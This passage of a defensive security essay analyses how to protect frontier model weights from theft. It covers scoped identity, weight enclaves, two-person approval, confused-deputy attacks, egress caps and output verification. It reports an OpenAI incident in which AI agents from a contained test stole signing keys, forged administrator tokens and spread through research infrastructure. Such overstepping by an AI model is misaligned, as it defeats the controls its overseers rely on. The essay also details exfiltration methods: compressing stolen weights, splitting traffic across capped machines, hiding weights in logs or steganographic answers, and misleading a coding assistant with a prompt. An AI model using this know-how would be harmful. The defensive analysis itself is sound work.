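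On July 13 the agents also stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign administrator tokens, and forged a token with it. Six days later, agents running on a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and made a new administrator token. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep hidden access to the server, because they could create new credentials at will. The company would have had to replace the key to stop them.

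OpenAI concluded that least privilege, the practice of giving each program only the permissions it needs, remains vital, but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. The agents took credentials, private data and source code, so the incident is evidence about how far an intruder can spread, but an intruder who starts in one of the 12 doesn't need to spread.

### Whether the theft becomes costlier

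One argument that per-job identity also makes attacks harder is that its credentials are short-lived. A permanent storage key in a configuration file works until somebody revokes it, and it often works from anywhere on the internet. A workload credential soon expires, and the storage system can refuse it if it is used from outside the cluster. These limits make credentials less useful to criminals who collect them in bulk to sort through later, criminals who buy them from others, and former employees who kept one.

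This argument is weaker for weight theft because one successful read is enough. Revoking a stolen credential for a customer database at least protects records added afterwards. A finished checkpoint doesn't change, so a thief who has copied it once has no reason to return.

A one-hour credential lifetime may be too long even against thieves who take the credential elsewhere. In the July incident, agents posted live Hugging Face credentials to their shared message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from a worker. Delinea reports that an agent logged in to the internal database six minutes after it became root on a node. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues more generally that AI is reducing the cost of attacks through speed, scale and easier entry. If so, credential expiry is losing some of its value, as are other defenses that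 work mainly by making attacks take more time and labor.

Per-job identity also forces the attacker to stay inside a running job. He loses access when the company restarts the job with clean software, whereas a permanent key would let him leave and come back months later. The longer he stays, the more chances the staff have to notice him. This would be a serious obstacle if copying the flagship took weeks, but it takes only 2.2 hours even at 1 Gbit/s, and inference servers commonly run for much longer than that.

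An egress cap could stretch the copying to weeks or months, and a criminal group would find it hard to stay hidden that long. An insider would find it easier, since he has a legitimate reason to be there. States are used to waiting, and RAND cites research showing that most advanced persistent threats, the well-resourced groups that settle into a network for the long term, go undiscovered for years.

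Per-job identity also lets the storage log show which job made each read. With a shared account, the log shows only that the cluster's account read the flagship, and any of 200 kinds of job could be responsible. Defenders can also raise an alarm on a single refused request if it comes from a job with no reason to read the flagship, such as a dashboard. Under the shared account, that request would have succeeded and looked like all the others.

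Per-job identity works well against an intruder who gets into one of the other 188 kinds of job and searches for the weights from there. It does little against an intruder already in the inference server, because the server reads the flagship model's weights every time it starts. Investigators may later be able to identify which job leaked the weights, but that would not undo the theft.

Insiders have the most to fear from attribution, since an employee can lose his job or go to prison. But a workload identity only identifies a program. To identify a person, the company also needs records of who submitted the job and who changed its code, and an insider can try to hide his change in software that a colleague will run. A criminal group in a country that won't extradite its members has less to fear, and so does an intelligence agency. If the log leads investigators to an undisclosed software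 flaw that the agency used, the vendor can fix it, and the agency can no longer use it against other targets. An agency might well accept that loss to steal a frontier model.

The last argument concerns the build pipeline, which turns source code and libraries into the images that jobs run. If the flagship's identities go only to images the company has built and signed, an attacker has to get his code into one of those images or exploit a flaw in a running server. The company can guard a build pipeline more closely than 200 live jobs by requiring a second person to approve each change, locking the libraries to versions it has checked, and running the builds on isolated machines.

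But the same pipeline probably builds all 12 images. An attacker who compromises it gets into all of them at once, so the calculation is the same as for the poisoned library. Pipelines also have valuable credentials of their own. In the July incident, agents found tokens for one of OpenAI's pipelines on the disk of a compromised worker machine. If a company hardens its pipeline but leaves the pipeline's tokens on ordinary machines, an attacker can use those tokens to get around the hardening.

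A well-guarded pipeline should lead many criminals to choose an easier victim. It protects less against an employee who approves changes, unless a second person actually reads them. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks are, so a company has little basis for claiming that its pipeline would delay an intelligence agency for long.

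## Reduce the code that may read the weights

With per-job identity, 12 kinds of job in the example cluster can still read the flagship model's weights. Some load the checkpoint only because that was the easiest way for a researcher to use the model. For example, an evaluation script that needs the model's answers to a few thousand questions can send them to the inference server and receive text, instead of loading the whole terabyte of weights. As RAND notes, most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to all of its weights.

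### Sorting the 12 kinds of job

A job needs the weight files if it changes the weights, runs the model itself, or reads and alters values inside the model while it runs. A job that needs only the model's outputs can call a service, a program that holds the weights and answers requests from other programs. Suppose the 12 kinds sort like this:

| Kind of job | What it needs from the flagship | Access |
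| --- | --- | --- |
| Further training | To update every weight | Files |
| Inference server | To run the model for everyone else | Files |
| Fine-tuning | To adjust the weights for a task | Files |
| Interpretability, internal | To read and alter values inside the model | Files |
| Interpretability, external | Answers and word probabilities | Service |
| Capability evaluations | Answers | Service |
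| Safety evaluations | Answers | Service |
| Training-data generation | Answers | Service |
| Grading of smaller models | Scores | Service |
| Coding assistant for staff | Answers | Service |
| Experiments with AI agents | Answers | Service |
| Tests before a release | Answers | Service |

Moving the last eight to the service leaves four kinds of job that can read the flagship. With the invented 1 percent yearly risk for each kind, the chance that attackers compromise at least one of them falls from 11.4 to 3.9 percent. At a 5 percent risk, it falls from 46.0 to 18.5 percent.

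Interpretability work is the hardest to sort. A service can easily return the probability the model gave each possible next word, but a researcher who wants to switch off part of the model and see what changes needs access to its internals. The company could add an operation for that to the service, but each new operation gives callers more control over the program that holds the weights. A service that ran any function a caller sent would be no safer than handing over the files. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, code with access to the weights should therefore offer only simple forms of access and use as little external code as possible, all of it well established.

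For SL5, RAND recommends developing something like a hardware security module for machine learning. Existing modules use a cryptographic key on request but don't release it, which is roughly what a company wants from a machine that holds a model.

### What the sorting leaves exposed

The four remaining kinds of job can still share a poisoned library. If all four load a library with a 20 percent chance of being poisoned during the year, the risk to the flagship is 23.2 percent, not much lower than the 29.1 percent for all 12 kinds. Sorting the jobs reduces the risk far more if only the eight callers use the library, because they no longer have the weights in memory.

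An attacker who gets into a caller can still attack the service from there. The eight callers send it requests all day, and a flaw like ShadowMQ would let one of those requests run code inside the server. If an intruder in a caller breaks into the service one time in ten, the yearly risk is 4.7 percent. If he succeeds half the time, it is 7.7 percent, and if he always succeeds, it is 11.4 percent, the same as before the sorting. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and that finding a particular bug is a detail.

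Taking away a job's permission to read the weights doesn't delete existing copies. The evaluation jobs used to load the checkpoint, so copies may remain in caches, shared folders and the disks of the machines they ran on. RAND calls centralizing the copies a prerequisite for many other controls. Under its SL2 benchmark, weights are kept on servers and off local devices, and its SL3 benchmark adds dedicated machines for them. A developer that offers its model through cloud partners has copies there too. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the measures introduced with Claude Opus 4, says that such partners must have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person and approval of access for model deployments.

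Callers also keep the model's outputs, which Thiergart and colleagues list among the assets to protect because an attacker could use them to train an imitation. RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many requests one credential can make. Per-job identity lets the service set a separate limit for each kind of caller and detect when the release tests send a hundred times their usual number of requests.

### The weight enclave

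Thiergart and colleagues build this sorting into the network. In their draft, jobs that need the weight files run inside a weight enclave with as little other software as possible. All other jobs run outside it, in a larger research network with no connection to the internet or any other external network. Staff can bring approved code into the enclave, and outside jobs can call the model through controlled interfaces. A physical bandwidth limit restricts how fast data can leave the enclave.

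Machines in the enclave run only programs on an approved list, a policy called allow-by-exception. To get on the list, a program must pass testing designed with state attackers in mind, and the company must then sign it cryptographically. The draft also bans interactive coding environments such as notebooks, where researchers can run code that nobody has tested or signed.

These rules would have disrupted the LiteLLM malware, because an enclave has no route to the attackers' server and its machines wouldn't run programs that aren't on the approved list. But the list has to cover scripts too, because otherwise an approved Python interpreter will run any script it receives. NIST's text for this control, which the draft reproduces, allows a company to list individual scripts and libraries as well as whole applications.

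An AI model stays in the enclave, but the code it writes for experiments runs in the larger network, on confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most capable models to write and run much of a company's research code, too quickly for people to review all of it. OpenAI's July 2026 incident is a good reason to keep such code away from the weights, because the agents that broke into the company's research infrastructure came from a test that was supposed to be contained.

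The example company could not adopt this design unchanged, because its flagship inference server takes requests from the public and the draft allows no publicly accessible components in the network. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose best models are worth more for internal research than for sale to customers. RAND makes an exception for models in production in its SL5 benchmark, but says serving them at that level needs more research and development. A company that sells access to its flagship can still separate the code that reads the weights from its callers and enforce an approved list, but it has to leave a path to the internet.

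The draft is version 0.1, from March 2026, and no later numbered version appears to be public as of October. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit that publishes it, is working on the next version, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a mentor profile from the research training program MATS.

### Requiring a second person

The process for changing an approved list also needs protection. If one engineer can add a program alone, so can anyone who steals that engineer's account. Two-party authorization requires a second person to agree before a sensitive action, such as adding a program, goes ahead.

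At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Thiergart and colleagues also require two people for operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them, and one of the two must hold the highest of their five clearance levels. They also suggest splitting a secret between the two, so that neither can act alone even by tampering with the approval software.

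Nevo's figure of 98 percent confidence in each employee implies a 2 percent chance that one approver is disloyal and a 0.04 percent chance that two independent approvers both are. This calculation overstates the protection because a loyal colleague who approves requests without reading them can also let a thief through, and the thief may be able to choose whom to ask. NIST suggests rotating approval duty, which makes collusion harder.

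Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which these measures were meant to satisfy, excludes "sophisticated" insiders from its threat model. It defines them as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore doesn't cover theft by any employee eligible to use the two-party procedure. The procedure still makes theft harder for these employees, but Anthropic didn't claim that it would stop them. It is better justified as a defense against an outsider who has taken over a single employee's account.

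Most reads of the weights happen without a person involved, such as when the scheduler restarts the inference server overnight. For jobs, the second person therefore has to give approval earlier, when someone changes the code or adds an image to the approved list. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, cryptographic signatures on all changes to it, and a named team responsible for its critical parts. It also put lists of approved programs on employees' devices, which it describes as blocking less sophisticated malware. These lists don't control what runs inside a job on the cluster.

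### The confused deputy

Moving eight kinds of job to a service creates a new risk. The service has permission to read the flagship and its callers don't, so a caller may try to trick the service into using that permission on its behalf. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in a 1988 paper.

Hardy's example was a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could choose a file to receive its debugging output. One user chose the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the user didn't.

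The same thing could happen to the weights. Suppose the example company offers fine-tuning as a service, and callers specify a starting checkpoint, training data and an output folder. A compromised evaluation job specifies the flagship, one trivial training example and its own folder. The service uses its own identity to read the flagship, changes the weights very slightly and writes the resulting terabyte to that folder, where the evaluation job can read it. The service contains no hostile code, and its activity looks like ordinary fine-tuning in the storage log.

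Passing on the caller's identity would stop this request:

1. The evaluation job authenticates to the fine-tuning service with its SVID.
2. The service obtains a token that names both the evaluation job and itself, and that only the storage system accepts.
3. The storage system checks whether the evaluation job may fine-tune the flagship, finds that it may not, and refuses.

The combined token is safer than forwarding the caller's own token, which the service could reuse elsewhere in the caller's name. But the company also has to write permissions that distinguish using the flagship model from reading its weights. If the storage system released weights only when the original caller had permission to read them, none of the eight callers could use the model.

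Some callers are allowed to fine-tune the flagship. If one of them is compromised, identity checks won't protect the weights, because the caller has permission both to start the job and to write the weights to its own folder. The company also needs a flow rule, such as requiring anything made from the flagship to stay in the same protected storage as the flagship.

The scheme protects the weights when a caller fools the service, but not when an attacker controls the service. Hostile code inside the service can ignore the caller's identity and use the weights already in memory.

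Unlike Hardy's compiler, a language model can be misled by a prompt. If the company lets its coding assistant open files, a caller can try to prompt it to open files that the caller isn't allowed to read. The assistant's tools should therefore run with the permissions of the employee or job making the request, never with those of the server that holds the weights.

### The cost to research

The change will probably cause little disruption for the eight callers. Their researchers have to rewrite some scripts and will sometimes wait for a busy server. The company may need fewer accelerators, because fewer jobs load their own copy of a very large model. If evaluations slow down answers to customers, the company can run a second instance of the same approved server.

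Most of the burden falls on fine-tuning and interpretability. An interpretability researcher may change an experiment twenty times in an afternoon, using each result to decide what to try next. If testing and signing each change takes a day, the same work takes four weeks. The researcher can do most of it on a smaller model outside the enclave and bring in only the final version, but some behavior appears only in the largest model. The draft would also hinder companies that train across several sites, because it keeps each enclave in one building and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may make distributed training infeasible.

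The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures like these, which they expected to harm productivity and collaboration. RAND thinks better interfaces considerably ease the conflict between security and productivity, because people can still use the model without being able to copy it. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) estimates that a company could introduce all 262 of its controls in six to 12 months. Anthropic reported that stricter code reviews had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because it uses Claude to help review routine changes, but it gave no measurements.

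Sorting the jobs and centralizing the copies of the weights therefore look worthwhile for almost any company with weights worth stealing. The ban on interactive coding is harder to justify against ordinary criminals, because a hardened service and a short list of authorized readers may already lead them to choose another target. The ban makes more sense against a state that can wait for a researcher to run a bad line of code.

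### Approved code can still be hostile

A signature doesn't show that code is harmless, since the example company signed the image that contained the hostile library. The SolarWinds attackers altered the company's software during the build, so SolarWinds itself signed the tampered update. The xz backdoor came from one of the project's maintainers, whom users relied on to keep such code out. Attestation can prove that a machine is running the approved code, but not that the code should have been approved.

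Reviewers can miss hostile code because its author is trying to hide it. The code may do nothing until a certain date, or until it detects a terabyte of weights in memory, in which case it will pass any test that doesn't reproduce those conditions. AI assistance lets reviewers cover more code, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can design code to fool AI reviewers too.

Non-malicious code can have exploitable flaws. An attack through ShadowMQ, for example, doesn't have to start a new program that the list could block. RAND also describes attacks that add no code and instead chain together fragments of code already on the machine.

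Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to restrict what approved code can do on the accelerators. Firmware could check that operations run only in an approved order, or the company could allow only large, combined operations that it has verified can't leak data, alone or in sequence. Their draft lists as an open question whether either is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Until a company can use such a restriction, a hostile library that passes review and ends up in the inference server has the same access to the flagship as before the sorting.

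## Limit how much data can leave

A hostile library in the flagship inference server can copy the weights from memory without failing an identity check, but it still has to send a terabyte of data outside the environment. An egress cap, an enforced limit on the rate or volume of data leaving it, slows that transfer.

A cap on outgoing data can protect weights because they are so much larger than what the model normally sends out. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes, and the flagship's weights are as large as 250 million such answers. A cap can therefore leave enough bandwidth for customers while making the weights take far too long to steal. It wouldn't protect most other secrets. A password or a customer list takes well under a second to send on almost any connection, so a cap low enough to hold it back would also cut off the company's customers.

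The company can limit outgoing data without knowing which job is hostile, because a device on the outgoing cable counts every byte, whichever job sent it. The theft takes just as long whether the thief's code is in a fine-tuning job, in the inference server, or in a poisoned library used by all 12 kinds of job that can read the flagship model's weights. Per-job identity can still help, because the company can give each job its own share of the total and investigate any job that exceeds it.

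### Setting the cap

The example cluster normally outputs 4 GB a day, an average of about 370 kbit/s. A cap at that rate would delay customers during every busy hour, so suppose the company allows twice as much, 740 kbit/s or 8 GB a day. Customers use half of that, and an attacker can use the other 4 GB a day without delaying anyone, so he needs 250 days to move 1 TB. In the busy variant, the average is 37 Mbit/s and the cap is 74 Mbit/s, which leaves him 400 GB a day, enough to move 1 TB in two and a half days.

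The attacker can shorten these times by compressing the weights before sending them, and the company can lengthen them by compressing the answers and lowering the cap to match.

| Tenfold compression of | Time to steal the flagship, normal output | Time to steal the flagship, busy variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 250 days | 2.5 days |
| The weights | 25 days | 6 hours |
| The answers | 2,500 days | 25 days |
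| Both | 250 days | 2.5 days |

The attacker could also use the whole connection, cutting off the customers. Without any compression, this halves the time to 125 days, but any company would notice an outage that long. With compressed weights in the busy variant, he would need only three hours, and an outage of that length on a Sunday night could pass for an ordinary fault.

The spare capacity matters more than the average. If the company set the cap only 10 percent above normal output, the attacker would have 0.4 GB a day and need nearly seven years to copy out the weights. Customers would wait at peak times, though the company could shorten the waits by running its own bulk work, such as generating training data, at night. It could also combine two limits, for example 740 kbit/s at any moment and 4.4 GB a day. This would let peak traffic through without letting the attacker use all the spare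 capacity in quiet hours, but unusually high demand could use up the day's allowance by evening.

### How far the weights compress

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, with good results up to about fourfold. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to answer quickly. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much smaller a thief can make a copy if he is willing to repair it before using it.

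Their method cuts each layer's weights into small groups and replaces every group with the closest match from a list of typical groups, so the thief sends only the list and each match's position in it. It then compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. At the other end, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model further to repair the damage.

Brown and colleagues measured quality on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, using MMLU and log loss on C4. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25 percent. C4 is a collection of web text, and log loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token, so lower is better.

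| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score | C4 log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 3.22 |

The paper describes the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression without a loss of downstream performance. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The claim of no loss fits the exam results better than the web text results. The exam score fell by only 1.6 points, but the rise in log loss on the web text means the model was as uncertain about each next token as if it had about 50 percent more plausible tokens to choose from.

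The larger model did worse, losing 22 points on the exam at 1.5 bits. But it also got far less repair training, 50 million tokens against 1 billion, so this doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, because the numerical error between the original and compressed weights stayed very low for Llama-3-70B down to 0.1 bits per weight, or 160-fold compression. They didn't run full evaluations on the Llama models, so we don't know how well the model would perform after that much compression.

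The example company already stores its flagship at 8 bits per weight, so a thief gains less from compression than these factors suggest. At 1.15 bits, the flagship would be 144 GB and take 36 days to copy out under the cap, or about nine hours in the busy variant. Tenfold compression would mean 0.8 bits per weight, which is between the two smallest versions of Qwen2-1.5B. That seems a reasonable assumption for someone setting a cap, but it could be too pessimistic, since neither test covers the long programming tasks for which someone might steal a frontier model. The thief also needs enough accelerators to retrain a trillion-parameter model, which would be harder for a criminal group to get than for a state.

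### How long a theft takes

Brown and colleagues also estimate how long it would take to steal a model of about GPT-4's size from a public service. They assume that the provider has already capped its traffic and checks the format of everything that leaves, so the attacker has to hide the weights in answers sent to fake accounts. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the bits each user receives in a day, *N* the number of fake accounts in use, and *s* the share of an answer that can carry hidden data. The paper assumes 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, compression to one thirty-second, up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to a tenth. With those upper values, the formula gives these times:

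| What each user receives in a day | Full weights | Compressed weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output matters even more than the compression. A company that offers video needs so much bandwidth that any cap high enough to allow it would barely slow a thief. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce sound and pictures, and limiting the traffic between them, so that only text has to leave the servers that hold the language model's weights.

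Compressing the weights to one thirty-second of their size leaves half a bit per weight. That is slightly less than in the most compressed version the paper tested, which lost eight points on the exam. The times that assume this compression are therefore somewhat optimistic for the thief.

The paper assumes that the provider has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the attack on any given day. For text alone, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is then about 0.25 percent with the full weights and 83 percent with the compressed ones. In the example cluster, where the theft takes 250 days, the same daily chance of detection gives the thief a 78 percent chance of finishing undetected. If the daily chance of detection is 1 percent, his chance falls to 8 percent, but compressing the weights tenfold shortens the theft to 25 days and raises his chance back to 78 percent. A cap of this size mainly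 gives the company's monitoring time to detect the theft, so it is of little use without monitoring.

The estimate treats the daily chance of detection as fixed, although a thief who sends more data is presumably easier to notice. It also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which staff might spot.

### Making the weights harder to steal

Brown and colleagues tested three defenses that change the weights. One used extra training to make the rows of each weight matrix less alike and so harder to compress. This made compression 3 to 10 percent less effective, which would add at most two and a half days to a 25-day theft.

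Another defense was to keep rearranging the weights while the model runs. A thief who takes them piece by piece over several weeks would have pieces from different arrangements that don't fit together. For example, the model's attention layers use only the product of two matrices, so the company can multiply one by an invertible matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse without changing the model's output. But because the product stays the same, a thief can use it to work out a common arrangement for all the pieces. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer and recovered its performance with only tens of training steps. Recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder, so the defense may still help.

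The researchers preferred the third defense, a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when the company made that copy. It takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer, and they could still read it without error after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it. A watermark doesn't slow the theft, but it can help investigators trace a stolen model if the company gets hold of the stolen weights.

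### From Greenblatt's proposal to Anthropic's controls

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for a cap in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. He compared how much a company's best model would write over its whole life with the size of its weights. Under the scaling rules of the time, training was most efficient with about 20 tokens of text per weight. He reasoned that a company expecting its model to write vastly more than it had read in training would do better to spend more on training. The number of tokens a model writes might therefore be similar to its number of weights, and he thought the total data sent out would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model.

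Greenblatt's example was a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, it would produce 800 trillion tokens, which at 4 bytes each is 3,200 TB, or 32 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt optimistically assumed that the company could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, or 10 TB in total. An experiment in the post's appendix got below 1 bit per token with small models but suggested that reaching 0.1 would need further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, the same as the weights.

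Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force an attacker to break into the building, and about a 60 percent chance that serious work on them would at least provide a useful line of defense. He said he wasn't a security expert and hadn't had one review the post.

Later traffic estimates are less favorable. The post *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) puts OpenAI's output at very roughly 1 TB of text a day and a frontier model at about 1 TB, so a cap alone would delay theft of the weights by about one day. If one model wrote all that text for six months, it would send out about 180 times its own size. That ratio is still within Greenblatt's few orders of magnitude, but the busy variant of the example cluster, at 400 GB a day, represents a large public service better than the normal variant does. One commenter estimated 1 to 10 TB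 per data center per day, with models of 1 to 10 TB.

Compressing the answers can recover some of this time. Greenblatt's scheme puts a weaker model, whose loss the company could tolerate, on both sides of the cap. The weaker model predicts each next token of the flagship's answer. The inner side sends only what the outer side needs to correct those predictions, so a predictable word takes almost no data and a surprising one takes more. The outer side then rebuilds the exact answer for the customer.

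Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how well this works. An ordinary small model compressed real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their original size. With add-ons trained for particular subjects, it reached about 9 percent, a little better than the tenfold compression in the example. When they also had the large model rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, the figure fell to about 3 percent on mathematics and programming problems, but the customer no longer receives the original wording.

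In their most extreme method, a small model attempts the problem and asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and the large model returns only ten bits. This fixed 23 to 72 percent of the small model's recoverable errors on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Much of the gain on the easier tests came from the small model checking its own work, since it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. A company couldn't yet rely on this method for paying customers.

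Anthropic announced a working version of the cap in May 2025. It called its egress bandwidth controls preliminary and more experimental than its other measures, which mostly followed what other companies already did. It gave no figure for the limit, but expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, "even if an attacker has compromised our systems significantly otherwise". Staff had to find out what data was leaving and why before they could limit it, which immediately improved their ability to detect attacks. Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, should that become necessary.

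*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic as a company that uses egress limits to get strong guarantees against theft. This claim goes further than Anthropic's own description. Two of Rinberg's coauthors on the compression paper work at Anthropic, which suggests continued interest in tighter limits but doesn't show that the company has introduced them.

### The hardware cap in the SL5 draft

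Thiergart and colleagues require a cap on the weight enclave's bandwidth in their draft SL5 standard. They attach it to SC-7(10), a control in NIST's catalogue that calls for organizations to prevent exfiltration and regularly test whether they do. NIST lists many techniques for this, such as inspecting traffic and watching for unusual volumes, but most of them depend on recognizing an attack. The draft adds the bandwidth cap, which hardware enforces so that it holds "even if attempts go undetected".

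The draft has each company set its own limit, low enough that theft would take unacceptably long for the attacker, given the size of the company's model and the attackers it expects. It also assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and requires other controls if it isn't.

The example cluster arguably meets that assumption with normal output but not in the busy variant. A company should compare output with the size to which a thief could compress the weights, because the thief would send the compressed copy. By that measure, the flagship's weights equal only 25 days of the normal cluster's output, a thin margin against a state willing to wait for years.

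The draft suggests ways to send less data out of the enclave. Systems that need large amounts of data from the model can move inside. The model's intermediate reasoning can stay there while only the answer leaves, and software inside can combine many results into a summary. A highly capable model could also send out just the plan for an experiment and let weaker models outside run it. These measures help less if the company has millions of customers, because it still has to send them their answers.

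The limiter is hard to build, partly because ordinary network equipment is too fast. The slowest common Ethernet speed, 10 Mbit/s, would let 1 TB out in about nine days, and the normal cluster needs a limit 13 times lower. Redwood Research's post proposes outgoing cables that physically can't carry more than the chosen rate. Splitters on these cables would feed several independent counters, some built by unusual manufacturing processes in case the standard hardware has a backdoor. Incoming data could use separate one-way cables. The device only has to count and delay bits, so a company can keep it simple enough to check thoroughly, which is impossible for an inference server with all its libraries.

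### Ways a cap fails

Much of the difficulty in keeping a cap comes from the company's own large transfers. Suppose it opens a second data center and has to copy the flagship model there. Under the 740 kbit/s cap, this would take 125 days even if no customer used the connection, so someone will ask for a faster link between the sites. Hostile code can use that link too, and if the second site has a looser cap, the weights can leave from there. The SL5 draft requires staff to carry such data on encrypted drives instead, which a thief could not read without the key.

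Training across several sites is worse because the machines must constantly exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. Even one 1 TB exchange a day needs a 93 Mbit/s link, which is fast enough for a thief to take the uncompressed flagship in a day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers bandwidth limits as a way to stop anyone from training a model across separate groups of chips, and suggests that a ten-hour wait for each exchange might be enough to deter them. That wait wouldn't deter a thief, so a link too slow for this kind of training can still be much too fast to protect the weights. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of carrying the updates between sites on drives once a day, but call the idea speculative.

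A cap can also fail if the company counts each exit's traffic separately. If 100 inference machines each have their own limit of 740 kbit/s, hostile code on all of them can send a different hundredth of the weights from each and copy out the whole flagship model in about 30 hours. Every dashboard would show a machine within its limit. The company has to enforce one total for everything that can reach the weights. Even two sites with separate caps would halve the time a thief needs.

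Exemptions have a similar effect. Engineers may leave backups, cloud storage and logs out of the total because these are large and seem harmless. If the company exempts 50 GB of logs a day, an attacker who can fill them with weights needs 20 days to get the weights out, or two days with tenfold compression, regardless of the cap on customer traffic. Crash reports can leak weights even without an attacker, since a copy of a failed program's memory may include them. *Verifying LLM Inference* recommends limiting every outgoing channel and requiring each message that leaves an inference server to match a request that came in. Hostile code could then send data only in response to an outside request. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls, and bypasses of them, among its remaining work.

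The limiter also has to be out of the attacker's reach. Kubernetes operators can set a maximum outgoing rate for a pod, but software on the node enforces it, and an attacker with root on that node can remove it. A separate firewall is better, unless an administrator's stolen password is enough to raise its limit. The strongest version would require staff to change the limit by hand at the device, with a second person present. That rule would be harder to follow in an emergency, because raising the limit is the quickest way to restore service during a traffic spike, and an attacker may be able to cause the spike.

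Some attacks don't require sending the weights over the network. Someone can carry the weights out on a drive, and an attacker who controls the servers can run the flagship model there and send out only the answers they want. Greenblatt thought such unmonitored use would be considerably less bad than theft but could still cause huge problems.

Any practical cap also lets small secrets through. *text compression can help secure model weights* gives the example of a team that runs a public model with a private add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes. The team sends out about 0.7 GB a day, and at that rate a thief could copy out the add-on in 20 minutes to eight hours. The key that decrypts a stored checkpoint is smaller still, so a thief who already has the encrypted file needs to send out only a few dozen bytes.

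## Check permitted outputs for hidden weight data

An egress cap slows the flagship inference server's answers but can't stop them. Most answers could be worded in several ways, so hostile code in the server can hide a little of the weights in text that reads normally, a technique called steganography.

The simplest checks examine only the text. A format filter flags patterns such as long strings of digits, and a perplexity filter uses a language model to flag text that is improbable as ordinary writing. Both take little compute, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* warns that a capable attacker can evade them. The company has the model, so it can do better by working out what the model should have written.

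### Re-running a sample of requests

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the sampler picks one with the help of random numbers. Those numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Anyone with the weights, the prompt, the settings and the seed can therefore repeat the choice. Verification by recomputation works like this:

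1. A gateway between the inference server and the users records each prompt and answer, the seed, and the versions of the model and code.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records and keeps its selection secret.
3. It runs each prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position in the answer.
4. It applies the recorded seed to those scores to find the token the model should have sent at each position.
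5. Where the inference server sent a different token, it measures how far apart the two were.
6. It combines the results from many tokens and alerts the security team if they differ more than an honest server's would.

The third step uses the answer as sent because a newly generated answer could diverge after one different token, making the rest impossible to compare. Using the sent answer also takes less computation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of this single pass at three to five times that of generating text. Checking every answer would therefore add very roughly 20 to 33 percent to the company's computing costs, and checking 1 percent of them would add about a third of a percent at most.

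Even an honest server's output doesn't always match. Computers round numbers as they add them, so changing the order of addition can slightly change the total, and the order depends partly on how many requests an accelerator is handling at once. If two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model outputs. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and that the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives.

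The fifth step separates rounding from tampering. A common type of sampler calculates a total for each token *i*,

zᵢ = lᵢ + T × gᵢ

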